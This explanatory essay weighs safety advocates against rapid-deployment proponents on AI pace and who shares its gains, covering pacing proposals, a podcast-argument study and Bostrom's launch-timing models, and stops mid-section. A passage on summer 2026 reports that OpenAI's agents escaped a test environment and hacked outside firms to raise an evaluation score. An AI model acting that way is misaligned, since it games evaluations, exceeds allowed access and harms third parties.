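# Why AI safety advocates and proponents of rapid AI deployment disagree over who gets the economic gains

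## Who wants faster AI, who wants slower AI, and what would each share?

Safety advocates and deployment proponents disagree about how quickly companies should build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and how quickly everyone else should start using them. Safety advocates want to restrict the development or release of AI to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or the loss of human control over AI systems. Deployment proponents want people to build and use AI quickly, with few restrictions aimed at such risks. Most people on both sides expect AI to create a great deal of wealth, but they disagree about who would receive it and when. Each side says its own policy would serve ordinary people better.

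### Four meanings of pace

People who argue about the pace of AI may mean any of four processes. Frontier development is building models more capable than any that exist now. Release is a company's decision to let outsiders use a finished model. Diffusion is the spread of existing AI into firms, public services and households. Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines.

A company can delay training new models without delaying the release of finished ones, or the reverse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, and separately paused the general release of new frontier models, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). While a company holds back a finished model, its staff may still use it, so the frontier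 can advance without benefiting anyone outside the company. A delay in training slows the frontier, but customers keep the models they already have.

Existing AI systems can keep spreading through the economy for years while development of more advanced ones is halted. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called for a halt to training the largest models. It explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the halt would not cover systems already on the market.

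Automation depends on the frontier, on diffusion, and on what employers choose to do. A hospital that buys a model to read scans may dismiss radiologists, or it may keep them and read more scans. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, a sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, told *AI & Tech Brief* that AI is likely to displace 10 per cent of jobs within the next decade (Guggenheim, 2026). Someone could accept that forecast and hold any view about how fast the frontier should move.

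AI companies are automating their own research, so each model helps build its successor. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, whether to curb this loop is the biggest question in the current debate over pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it.

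### Four kinds of distribution

"Sharing the gains" is just as ambiguous. It most often refers to the division between workers and owners. Economists measure this with the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Suppose a country earns 100 units of income and its labour share is 60 per cent, so workers receive 60. If automation raises income to 130 but the labour share falls to 45 per cent, workers receive 58.5, slightly less than before, even though the country is 30 per cent richer. If the labour share had fallen only to 50 per cent, workers would have received 65. A forecast of fast growth is therefore not enough to tell whether workers will gain.

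Owners of AI companies are already seeing gains. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) points out that SpaceX, which now develops AI as well as rockets, sold shares in June 2026 partly on the promise of superhuman AI, and that the sale briefly made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire.

The gains also differ between countries. The leading AI companies are mostly American and Chinese, so their profits are earned and taxed there first, but cheap medical advice or tutoring could reach anywhere with phones and electricity.

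People who die during a ten-year delay in AI lose everything it would have brought them in those years and after, though people born at the end of the delay may lose very little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors found a cure for only a few years later. But a catastrophe would take the gains from everyone alive and everyone who might have been born later.

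Sharing the income from AI is different from sharing power over it. A government could tax an AI company heavily and pay every citizen a dividend, while the company's executives still decided what the most capable systems do. A developer could also give away some control without paying anyone, by publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the question of who would have power over a slowdown. He agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but objects to letting the head of the company that is winning it set the pace for everyone.

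### From the pause letter to the pacing essays

The first large public campaign to slow the development of frontier AI began in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The institute also raised the question of distribution, asking whether people should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and arguing that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. A year later, more than 30,000 people had signed, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). The heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were not among the first signatories, as Semafor noted in *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), and no major laboratory paused.

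That October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the best-known statement of the opposite view. He opens with a list of what he calls lies about technology, quoted by 404 Media, which includes the claims that technology takes jobs, reduces wages and increases inequality. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes in a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

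Andreessen argues that lower prices would spread the gains. He says technology should make goods cheaper until as many prices as possible are effectively zero, so that a given wage buys far more. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the value it produces. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

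A reviewer, also in Fortune (2023), doubted that anyone was seriously asking for slower AI in science and medicine. That doubt is fair with regard to the pause letter, since the institute left existing tools alone, but it answers only part of Andreessen's point. Researchers may need a more capable general model to find a given cure, and a limit on general models would then delay the cure, even unintentionally. Safety advocates who expect AI to do a lot for medicine have to take that delay into account.

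In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed.

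In the summer of 2026, the argument over pace moved inside the AI companies. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on an evaluation. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading proponent of acceleration, afterwards said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

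A week after the disclosure, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives, and Amodei was one of them. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories argue that each company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build those means. As The Decoder observed, they want the ability to slow AI development but do not ask anyone to use it yet, which helps to explain how people who disagree about much else could sign the letter.

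In September, Amodei asked for a slowdown. He said recursive self-improvement had begun to speed up progress across the industry, and he feared that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage if it misbehaved as OpenAI's had. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each frontier company with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

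He also said he had seen little value in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, so the extra months would have been of little use. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he acknowledges that any delay would also postpone benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth.

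His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November and turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

- companies would assess the risks of their frontier models, including models they use only internally;
- government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit those models, and government could block a training run as well as a release;
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies;
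- a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one;
- an expert agency would hold back models that crossed set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

None of the five principles concerns how income is divided. Amodei again lists what is at stake, this time medicine, science and poverty reduction, and he rejects stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable. He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days under the fourth principle. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

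OpenAI answered within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, the technology analyst Michael Parekh (2026) sees the main difference between Amodei and OpenAI in who would enforce the limits. He writes that Amodei wants enforcement by Congress and an agency with the power to stop a training run, while OpenAI names no government role.

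### What the groups want

Safety advocates differ considerably in what they want. Some want a ban on superintelligence, some want a temporary pause, and others want pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, backs several of Amodei's legislative proposals. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that by racing towards superintelligence, the company pushes its rivals to race too.

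Proponents of rapid deployment also differ among themselves. Market optimists such as Andreessen trust competition to pass the gains on to consumers. Effective accelerationists, an online movement that overlaps with them, believe unrestricted technological progress will solve poverty, war and climate change. Some of them also want to spread consciousness through the universe. Others, who need not trust markets, argue that each year of delay means illness and death among people alive now that AI might have prevented.

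Another group wants above all to stay ahead of China in AI. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the US administration's goal as American "dominance" in AI through rapid development and export. People in both camps share this motive. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would restrict China's access to advanced chips and use the lead to allow more time for safety work.

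Labour advocates and AI ethics researchers fit neither side. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, an essay on an online forum, helps explain why. It divides the debate among boosters, doomers and realists, and argues that on almost every important issue two of these groups unite against the third. Doomers and realists both think boosters play down serious risks. Realists and boosters both think talk of extinction distracts people. Boosters and doomers both think AI is advancing extremely quickly and realists refuse to see it. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center similarly divides the debate among accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics.

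Labour advocates care most about how fast employers introduce automation and on what terms. Their position is close to that of the people the journalist Jasmine Sun calls AI populists, who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in June 2026, Sun describes protests and votes against data centres, as well as a few violent attacks, and predicts that the anger will last until people feel they will share in the gains.

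AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance, and the concentration of wealth and power behind AI. Maréchal, for instance, regards the promise of superintelligence as speculative hype and asks why a society should bet its economy on it. The boundary between ethics and safety research is not sharp. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) treats the quarrel between "ethics" and "alignment" as a caricature of two groups whose members hold many combinations of views.

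The table gives each group's typical position. Individuals depart from it.

| Group | Preferred pace | Preferred way of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates: ban | No superintelligence without scientific agreement and public support; existing AI may spread | No common scheme; the public decides whether anyone builds it |
| Safety advocates: pause or pacing | A halt or slowdown at the frontier, sometimes in release; diffusion continues | No common scheme; more time for public decisions |
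| Market optimists | Fast in all four senses | Falling prices and new kinds of work; Andreessen opposes a basic income |
| Effective accelerationists | As fast as possible, above all at the frontier | Growth itself; little interest in redistribution |
| Advocates for people alive now | Fast wherever AI could save or improve lives | Early access to treatments; open on taxes and payments |
| Advocates of outrunning China | Faster than China at the frontier, with wide export | Gains for their own country and its allies first; open on the division at home |
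| Labour advocates and AI populists | Slower automation, or automation on terms workers accept; often no fixed view of the frontier | Wages, bargaining power, taxes or public ownership |
| AI ethics researchers | Limits on harmful uses now; no race to superintelligence | Less concentrated wealth and power; a say for the people affected |

People who want frontier AI development to slow down can still disagree completely about ownership. Amodei runs a company that listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and had been boasting, in Karpf's words, of a $30 trillion market. His five principles would leave the returns with its shareholders, which AI populists oppose. Among those who want faster development, Andreessen would let market prices determine how the gains are shared, while someone who wants quick cures for people alive today could consistently want a public health service to pay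 for them.

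## Is the disagreement about facts, forecasts or values?

People can disagree about AI policy because they expect different outcomes or because they have different values. A union official who opposes automation because she expects it to put her members out of work might change her mind if new jobs appeared. But new jobs may make no difference to her if she thinks it wrong to make people retrain at fifty so that shareholders can earn more.

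In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) showed people short descriptions of conflicts, some about what causes what and others about what is desirable. Participants could tell the two kinds apart, and they expected the conflicts over values to be more hostile and harder to resolve.

Two of those researchers then applied the distinction to AI. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, which features two- to three-hour interviews with researchers, technology executives and other public figures. A revised and much larger version came out in September 2026.

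### From interviews to chains of premises

The researchers used language models to do most of the reading. The models divided each transcript into passages on a single topic, summarised them and extracted each argument as a chain, with a conclusion and its supporting premises. A DeepSeek model and a Claude model worked separately, and a third model compared their answers and made the final decision.

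The models sorted premises into five types, which these claims from the interviews illustrate:

- **Factual:** something is or was the case. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in AI companies, said that software can replace routine office jobs such as data entry.
- **Forecast:** something will happen, with no cause given. Lee also said that AI would displace few workers in the next five years and then many more.
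- **Causal:** one thing leads to another. Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said that automation produces gaps in wealth.
- **Definitional:** a term covers certain things and not others. Andreessen said that claims nobody can test are speculation and not science.
- **Evaluative:** something is good or bad. Altman said it is desirable to move people from worse jobs to better ones.

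The models also added unstated premises that a speaker's conclusion needed. For example, if a guest argued that governments must act because AI will cause mass unemployment, a model could add that mass unemployment is bad.

The September 2026 version contains 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. The models labelled each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. The researchers chose extinction, employment and social relationships for close comparison. Within each topic, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same person.

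For each pair, the models first checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for the conflicting premises and called each conflict a divergence. They then checked whether each divergence would disappear if the speakers settled one of their other differences. A divergence that does not depend on any other is a root divergence, and a pair can have several.

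The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they have seven disagreements about the risk of it from AI, three of which are fundamental. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so engineers can add safeguards along the way. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves until nobody can guarantee control. The models traced the other four disagreements to this one, including a dispute over whether rules such as "obey humans" can be made reliable. The two men also disagree about whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether past success in countering dangerous technologies is relevant when a single failure could cause extinction.

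### Jobs compared with extinction

Guests reached 66 optimistic and 36 pessimistic conclusions about employment. When an optimistic conclusion is paired with a pessimistic one, the two contradict each other in only 36.9 per cent of cases, compared with 82.0 per cent on extinction. The table gives the results for all three topics, and its lower rows show the average share of each type of root divergence in a contradictory pair.

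| | Employment | Extinction | Social relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic conclusions | 66 | 87 | 36 |
| Pessimistic conclusions | 36 | 106 | 29 |
| Opposed pairs compared | 2,358 | 9,182 | 1,030 |
| Pairs that contradict each other | 36.9% | 82.0% | 25.7% |
| Roots: forecasts | 47.8% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Roots: causal claims | 37.8% | 40.2% | 42.3% |
| Roots: facts | 7.5% | 19.0% | 6.9% |
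| Roots: values | 6.7% | 11.1% | 29.6% |
| Roots: definitions | 0.2% | 4.0% | 10.4% |

Optimists and pessimists about jobs often address different questions, so both can be right. Five guests argued that machines will free people from dangerous or tedious work, and four argued that people who lose their jobs also lose a source of identity that no payment can replace.

When two conclusions about employment conflict, the guests mostly disagree about what will happen and why. Forecasts and causal claims account for more than 85 per cent of the root divergences. Values account for 6.7 per cent, although they make up about 16 per cent of the premises behind these conclusions. Guests on both sides appeal to values, but those values seldom conflict.

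Each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, so these percentages come from fewer independent opinions than there are pairs. Truong and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions. Forecasts still exceeded their share of the premises by 18 to 40 percentage points, and values fell short of theirs by 5 to 12 points.

Lee's disagreement with the economist Paul Krugman is typical. Krugman rejected a universal basic income because he did not see robots taking everyone's jobs. Lee thought software could already replace several kinds of routine work and that displacement would accelerate. In the models' analysis, they disagreed about a fact, whether AI was already displacing many workers, and a forecast, whether it would. Time and measurement can help a lot to settle both, so the researchers consider the employment debate the most resolvable of the three. Lee gave his interview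 in 2019, so the five quiet years he expected have passed.

The extinction debate depends more on how the technology works, above all on whether people can control a system more capable than they are. It also has a larger share of value disagreements, but a few of these are about standards of evidence, and people on opposite sides of them may agree entirely about which outcomes would be bad. For example, the physicist Guillaume Verdon and the philosopher Nick Bostrom differed over whether estimates of risk justify action. The models labelled that dispute "epistemic", which is not one of the five types, and the researchers reclassified it as evaluative.

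The results for social relationships show that the method can find value disagreements when speakers voice them. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, said that most conversations with its chatbot make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that, but he objected to replacing human company with AI at all. The models classified every disagreement between the two as one about values.

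### What the guests said about who gains

The appendix to the September 2026 version lists the arguments on each side of the employment debate. One group contains 13 optimistic and 8 pessimistic chains of argument about whether the gains spread or concentrate without deliberate policy.

Six guests made the main pessimistic argument, that automation displaces workers while the wealth goes to a few people or to groups that are already advantaged. They said that access to the new jobs depends on education, region or country, and that people who fall behind then fall further behind. They thought the redistribution and coordinated policy needed to correct this would be difficult. Another guest said that trucking companies choose the most profitable automation. The new equipment removes experienced drivers' advantage and lowers their wages, and the losses are concentrated in particular towns.

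On the optimistic side, five guests said that retraining and education can get workers through the change, as they did in earlier technological revolutions. Two thought job losses would be acceptable if displaced workers received an income. One blamed inequality on political decisions, such as those about unions, because countries with similar technology have had very different results. Another proposed that workers form "data unions" and earn money for improving AI systems. There was also a warning that a central system of basic income would attract people who want power, and a suggestion that tax credits for low earners could offset the effects of automating low-wage work. The remaining guest thought that society could deal with job losses and that abuse of concentrated power was a greater danger.

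None of these optimists relied on markets alone to share the gains. The case for doing so appears elsewhere in the list, where eight guests argued that new jobs have always made up for those that automation destroyed, and seven expected cheaper and better services to benefit consumers and society broadly. Truong and colleagues conclude that both sides largely agree that institutions matter for distribution. They differ over how hard the problem is and whether the harms correct themselves, which is an economic question that evidence can at least narrow.

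The researchers did not look for root divergences in the topics closest to the dispute between safety advocates and deployment proponents. The pace of AI development and deployment was the most common topic, with 427 entries. Economic inequality had 66 entries, of which 30 were optimistic and 22 pessimistic. The concentration of corporate and state power had 138, of which 101 were pessimistic. Guests were much more pessimistic about who would hold power than about who would get the money, but nobody has yet measured how much of either disagreement is about values.

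Someone can be optimistic about jobs without supporting rapid deployment. The roboticist Sergey Levine told Fridman that the risks of current AI come from unreliable systems and human misuse, not from systems that are too capable. The models labelled that conclusion both optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about reliability. Similarly, a safety advocate could expect AI to create plenty of jobs, provided that people remain in control of it.

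### Altman and Dalio

Altman and Dalio disagree about values more than most of the guests do. In his 2023 interview, Altman said that every technological revolution eliminates some jobs, improves others and creates new ones. He expected AI to do the same and to make society and individuals much richer, so he saw no cause for concern. Dalio, interviewed in 2019, thought automation was beneficial on average, but said it also displaces workers, widens gaps in wealth and opportunity, and leaves people disenfranchised. He wanted leaders to treat it as an emergency and make a serious plan.

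Both men expect jobs to disappear, and both expect people to be better off on average. The models found four root divergences between them:

- whether automation makes people in general richer or widens the gaps between them (causal);
- whether new jobs will repair the damage or only deliberate policy can (causal);
- whether the transition is desirable or a serious harm that threatens social stability (value);
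- whether a change that helps people on average but harms many of them calls for urgent intervention (value).

The researchers call this a rare pair. The 6.7 per cent is an average over 833 contradictory pairs, and values play little or no part in most of them. If values accounted for half the disagreement in every pair where they played a part, as they do here, about 13 per cent of pairs would produce that average.

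Much of the employment debate is about whether AI will replace workers at all. Altman and Dalio agree that it will replace some, which leaves the questions of who gains and what the winners owe the losers. The answers depend partly on how much extra weight a person gives to harm to the worse off. If other people come to agree about how many jobs AI destroys, values may account for more of their remaining disagreement.

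The two value disagreements are less certain than their labels suggest. In both, Dalio's side rests on a premise he had not stated, so the models supplied it. The third divergence arguably fails the researchers' own test for a contradiction, because a person could welcome better jobs and still regard disenfranchisement as a serious harm. The fourth may depend on the second, because Altman might well want an emergency plan too if he came to believe that the damage would not repair itself.

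### How far the numbers can be trusted

The method probably misses some value disagreements because the models did not count differences of emphasis as contradictions. If one guest talks only about cheaper services and another only about lost livelihoods, and neither denies what the other says, the analysis excludes the pair, even though the two may weigh the same consequences very differently. Differences in values could therefore partly explain why 63 per cent of the opposed pairs on employment do not contradict each other.

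Guests also left more than 90 per cent of their moral premises unstated in the first version of the study. A model that has to supply a missing premise tends to produce one that few people would dispute, such as that unemployment is bad. Two speakers with quite different ideas of a fair society could then appear to share values.

By definition, a forecast premise comes without a cause, so a premise is sometimes a forecast only because the guest didn't explain further. Someone who says only that new jobs will appear may have a theory of labour markets in mind, or may not worry much about the people who lose their jobs in the meantime. The models record a forecast in either case.

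The line between forecasts and causal claims is also blurred. The models classified Altman and Dalio's dispute over who gets richer as causal, although Altman's half is a forecast. In the 2025 version, which had only 24 chains on employment, the researchers traced the employment debate mainly to causal claims. In the larger version, forecasts were the largest source. The combined share of the two types is therefore more reliable than the split between them.

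Two human reviewers read 200 extracted chains, found no invented content and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how the models compared the chains. All three models agreed in 75.7 per cent of cases on whether a pair about employment was contradictory. The two models that worked separately found the same conflict, in exactly the same premises, in 57.1 per cent of cases. When they did, they agreed on its type 82.9 per cent of the time.

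Fridman's choice of guests limits the results further. In the first version, more than 60 per cent of the people who discussed AI risk were academics or technology executives, and about 12 per cent were women. A podcast with more call-centre workers and fewer executives might have produced sharper disagreement over what displaced workers deserve.

The interviews also span many years, since the podcast began in 2018. Guests became somewhat more pessimistic after ChatGPT's release, yet the researchers paired conclusions regardless of date. As a result, Dalio appears to contradict an argument that Altman made more than three years later, about much more capable machines. Most of the interviews took place before the 2026 arguments over pacing.

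Finally, a guest's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Truong and colleagues assume that speakers try to be coherent, but not that they are sincere. An executive who would profit from automation has good reason to predict on a podcast that displaced workers will find new jobs, rather than say he does not mind if they don't. Even a sincere guest can be mistaken, because, as Koçak and colleagues point out, people may not be able to identify what has driven their own preferences.

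### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

If people disagree mainly about forecasts, sharing their evidence might bring their views closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this for the risk of extinction from AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an earlier experiment that Truong's team cites. In April and May 2023, they brought together 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven were AI experts worried about the technology. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events.

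The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Both groups read, debated and made forecasts about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Not all of this small change came from the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

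Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. The groups also largely agreed on how capable AI would become, with both thinking it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. But the worried participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

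The two groups reached these dates through different habits of thought. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for probabilities but not about their values, so they could not tell how much values mattered. But their experiment shows that people can disagree about a forecast for reasons that new evidence does not easily change.

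The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that even this answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent. They made those estimates three years before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and some might answer differently now.

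Short-term accuracy also has not shown which kind of forecaster to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the experiment, later scored 38 predictions from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts did equally well on questions that resolved by mid-2025, and both underestimated AI progress.

Neither group's view on whether AI might wipe out humanity seemed to depend much on AI's near-term economic effects. Even conclusive evidence about who gains from automation would have done little to narrow these participants' disagreement.

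## Who loses most if advanced AI is delayed?

The old and the sick are the most likely to die during a delay in advanced AI, and the poor tend to die sooner than the rich. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related and other diseases. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, 62 million people would die because of a year's delay. Two people who agree that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone can therefore still disagree about whether to build it.

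Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning that AI might destroy humanity, has developed this argument in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He leaves out people who might be born later, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. He says this view may be part of a sound moral outlook, but does not claim that it is correct.

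### The surgery argument

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for severe heart disease, because a patient who declines the operation will die of the disease. He thinks this fits better than the comparison some safety advocates make to Russian roulette, which a person can decline to play and stay healthy.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It has five quantities:

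- x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once;
- m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence;
- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch;
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence;
- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If the chance of dying is the same every year, remaining life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance. A yearly chance of 2.5 per cent, for example, gives 40 years. Without a launch, then, a person can expect q₀/m₀ years of life, adjusted for quality. With a launch, the person can expect (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. The launch is better when the second amount is larger, which happens when

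x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left to live, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If quality of life stays the same, the highest risk of death worth accepting from a launch is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent.

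If superintelligence adds only 20 years, life expectancy rises from 40 to 60, and the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent.

These thresholds indicate only whether a launch raises life expectancy. When readers took the first to mean that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied in a forum discussion of the paper that this would be highly misleading. The rule treats every year of life as equally valuable, so a coin flip between doubling a person's remaining life and ending it at once counts as no better or worse than declining the bet. Bostrom observes that few people would take it.

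### How long to wait

In practice, the choice is usually whether to launch now or after more safety research. Bostrom's second model compares how much a year of that research would reduce the risk with how many people would die during that year.

Suppose a launch has a 20 per cent risk of failure and research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and they would have had an 80 per cent chance of a successful launch, so waiting also loses about 2 points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk is 50 per cent, a year of research lowers it by 5 points and loses little more than 1, so it is worth waiting more than nine years.

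The table gives some of Bostrom's results for a life expectancy that rises from 40 years to 1,400.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

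The best delay is shorter when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon passes, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. With a risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, the best choice under the model is to launch immediately. A safety advocate would take the same facts as a reason to find better research methods before launching.

The results also depend heavily on how people value the future. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 per cent, so a year of life counts for 3 per cent less for each year further into the future it falls. Distant centuries then lose most of their value, and the best delay in the coin-flip case rises from zero to 29 years. If he also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, the best delay falls back to zero. If he then adds that each extra year of life matters less than the one before, it becomes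 4.4 years. He advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

A later version of the model separates the time before anyone can build the system from a deliberate pause once it exists. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up when researchers can study the finished system. He assumes that the risk then falls by 70 per cent a year for about four months, by 25 per cent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause ends when one of the two faster periods does, after either four months or 1.3 years. The case for a short, late pause therefore depends mostly on his assumption about when research will be productive.

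His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then be ready to pause before putting it into wide use. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent.

The economist Li Gan models the timing of a pause differently in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), assuming that safety knowledge protects every later AI system. An early pause therefore reduces the danger over more of AI's development. A late pause is worth more only if research has become sufficiently more productive by then, as Bostrom expects. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little depends on a similar judgement.

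Gan's model also estimates how much AI users would lose from a delay. He uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. A company could instead do safety research first and then follow its original development schedule up to a year late. One such plan lowers the risk to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it in the first two. The plan works only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

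### The old, the sick and the poor

The best date to launch advanced AI varies widely between people. By Bostrom's rule, an 80-year-old with 8 years left who could gain another 20 should accept a risk of up to 71 per cent. A 20-year-old with 60 years left who could gain the same 20 should accept no more than 25 per cent. Unlike the young, many of the old and the gravely ill also cannot wait for safer technology. People whose lives are miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

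Bostrom then adds prioritarianism, the view that a given benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If the worse off have more to gain from speed and their gains count for more, superintelligence should arrive sooner than the earlier models recommend. Bostrom reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

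This argument assumes that someone with few years left is badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who reaches about 70 has instead had a full life and gains little from living much longer. The worst off are then the young who might die before 70. An early launch could kill them and would offer the old little, so on this view the best launch date moves significantly later.

Bostrom replies that long lives seem to lose their value because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives even in bad conditions. It does not settle whether the young have a stronger claim to protection, since someone can believe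 that an 80-year-old's life is precious and still think it fairer to let a child reach 80 first.

### If only some people get the treatment

In Bostrom's models everyone gets the longer life. He acknowledges that people in leading countries, or those behind a successful launch, might benefit more, but he treats this as outside his paper's scope. The following extension of his simplest model is not his, and it shows how much the distribution of benefits matters.

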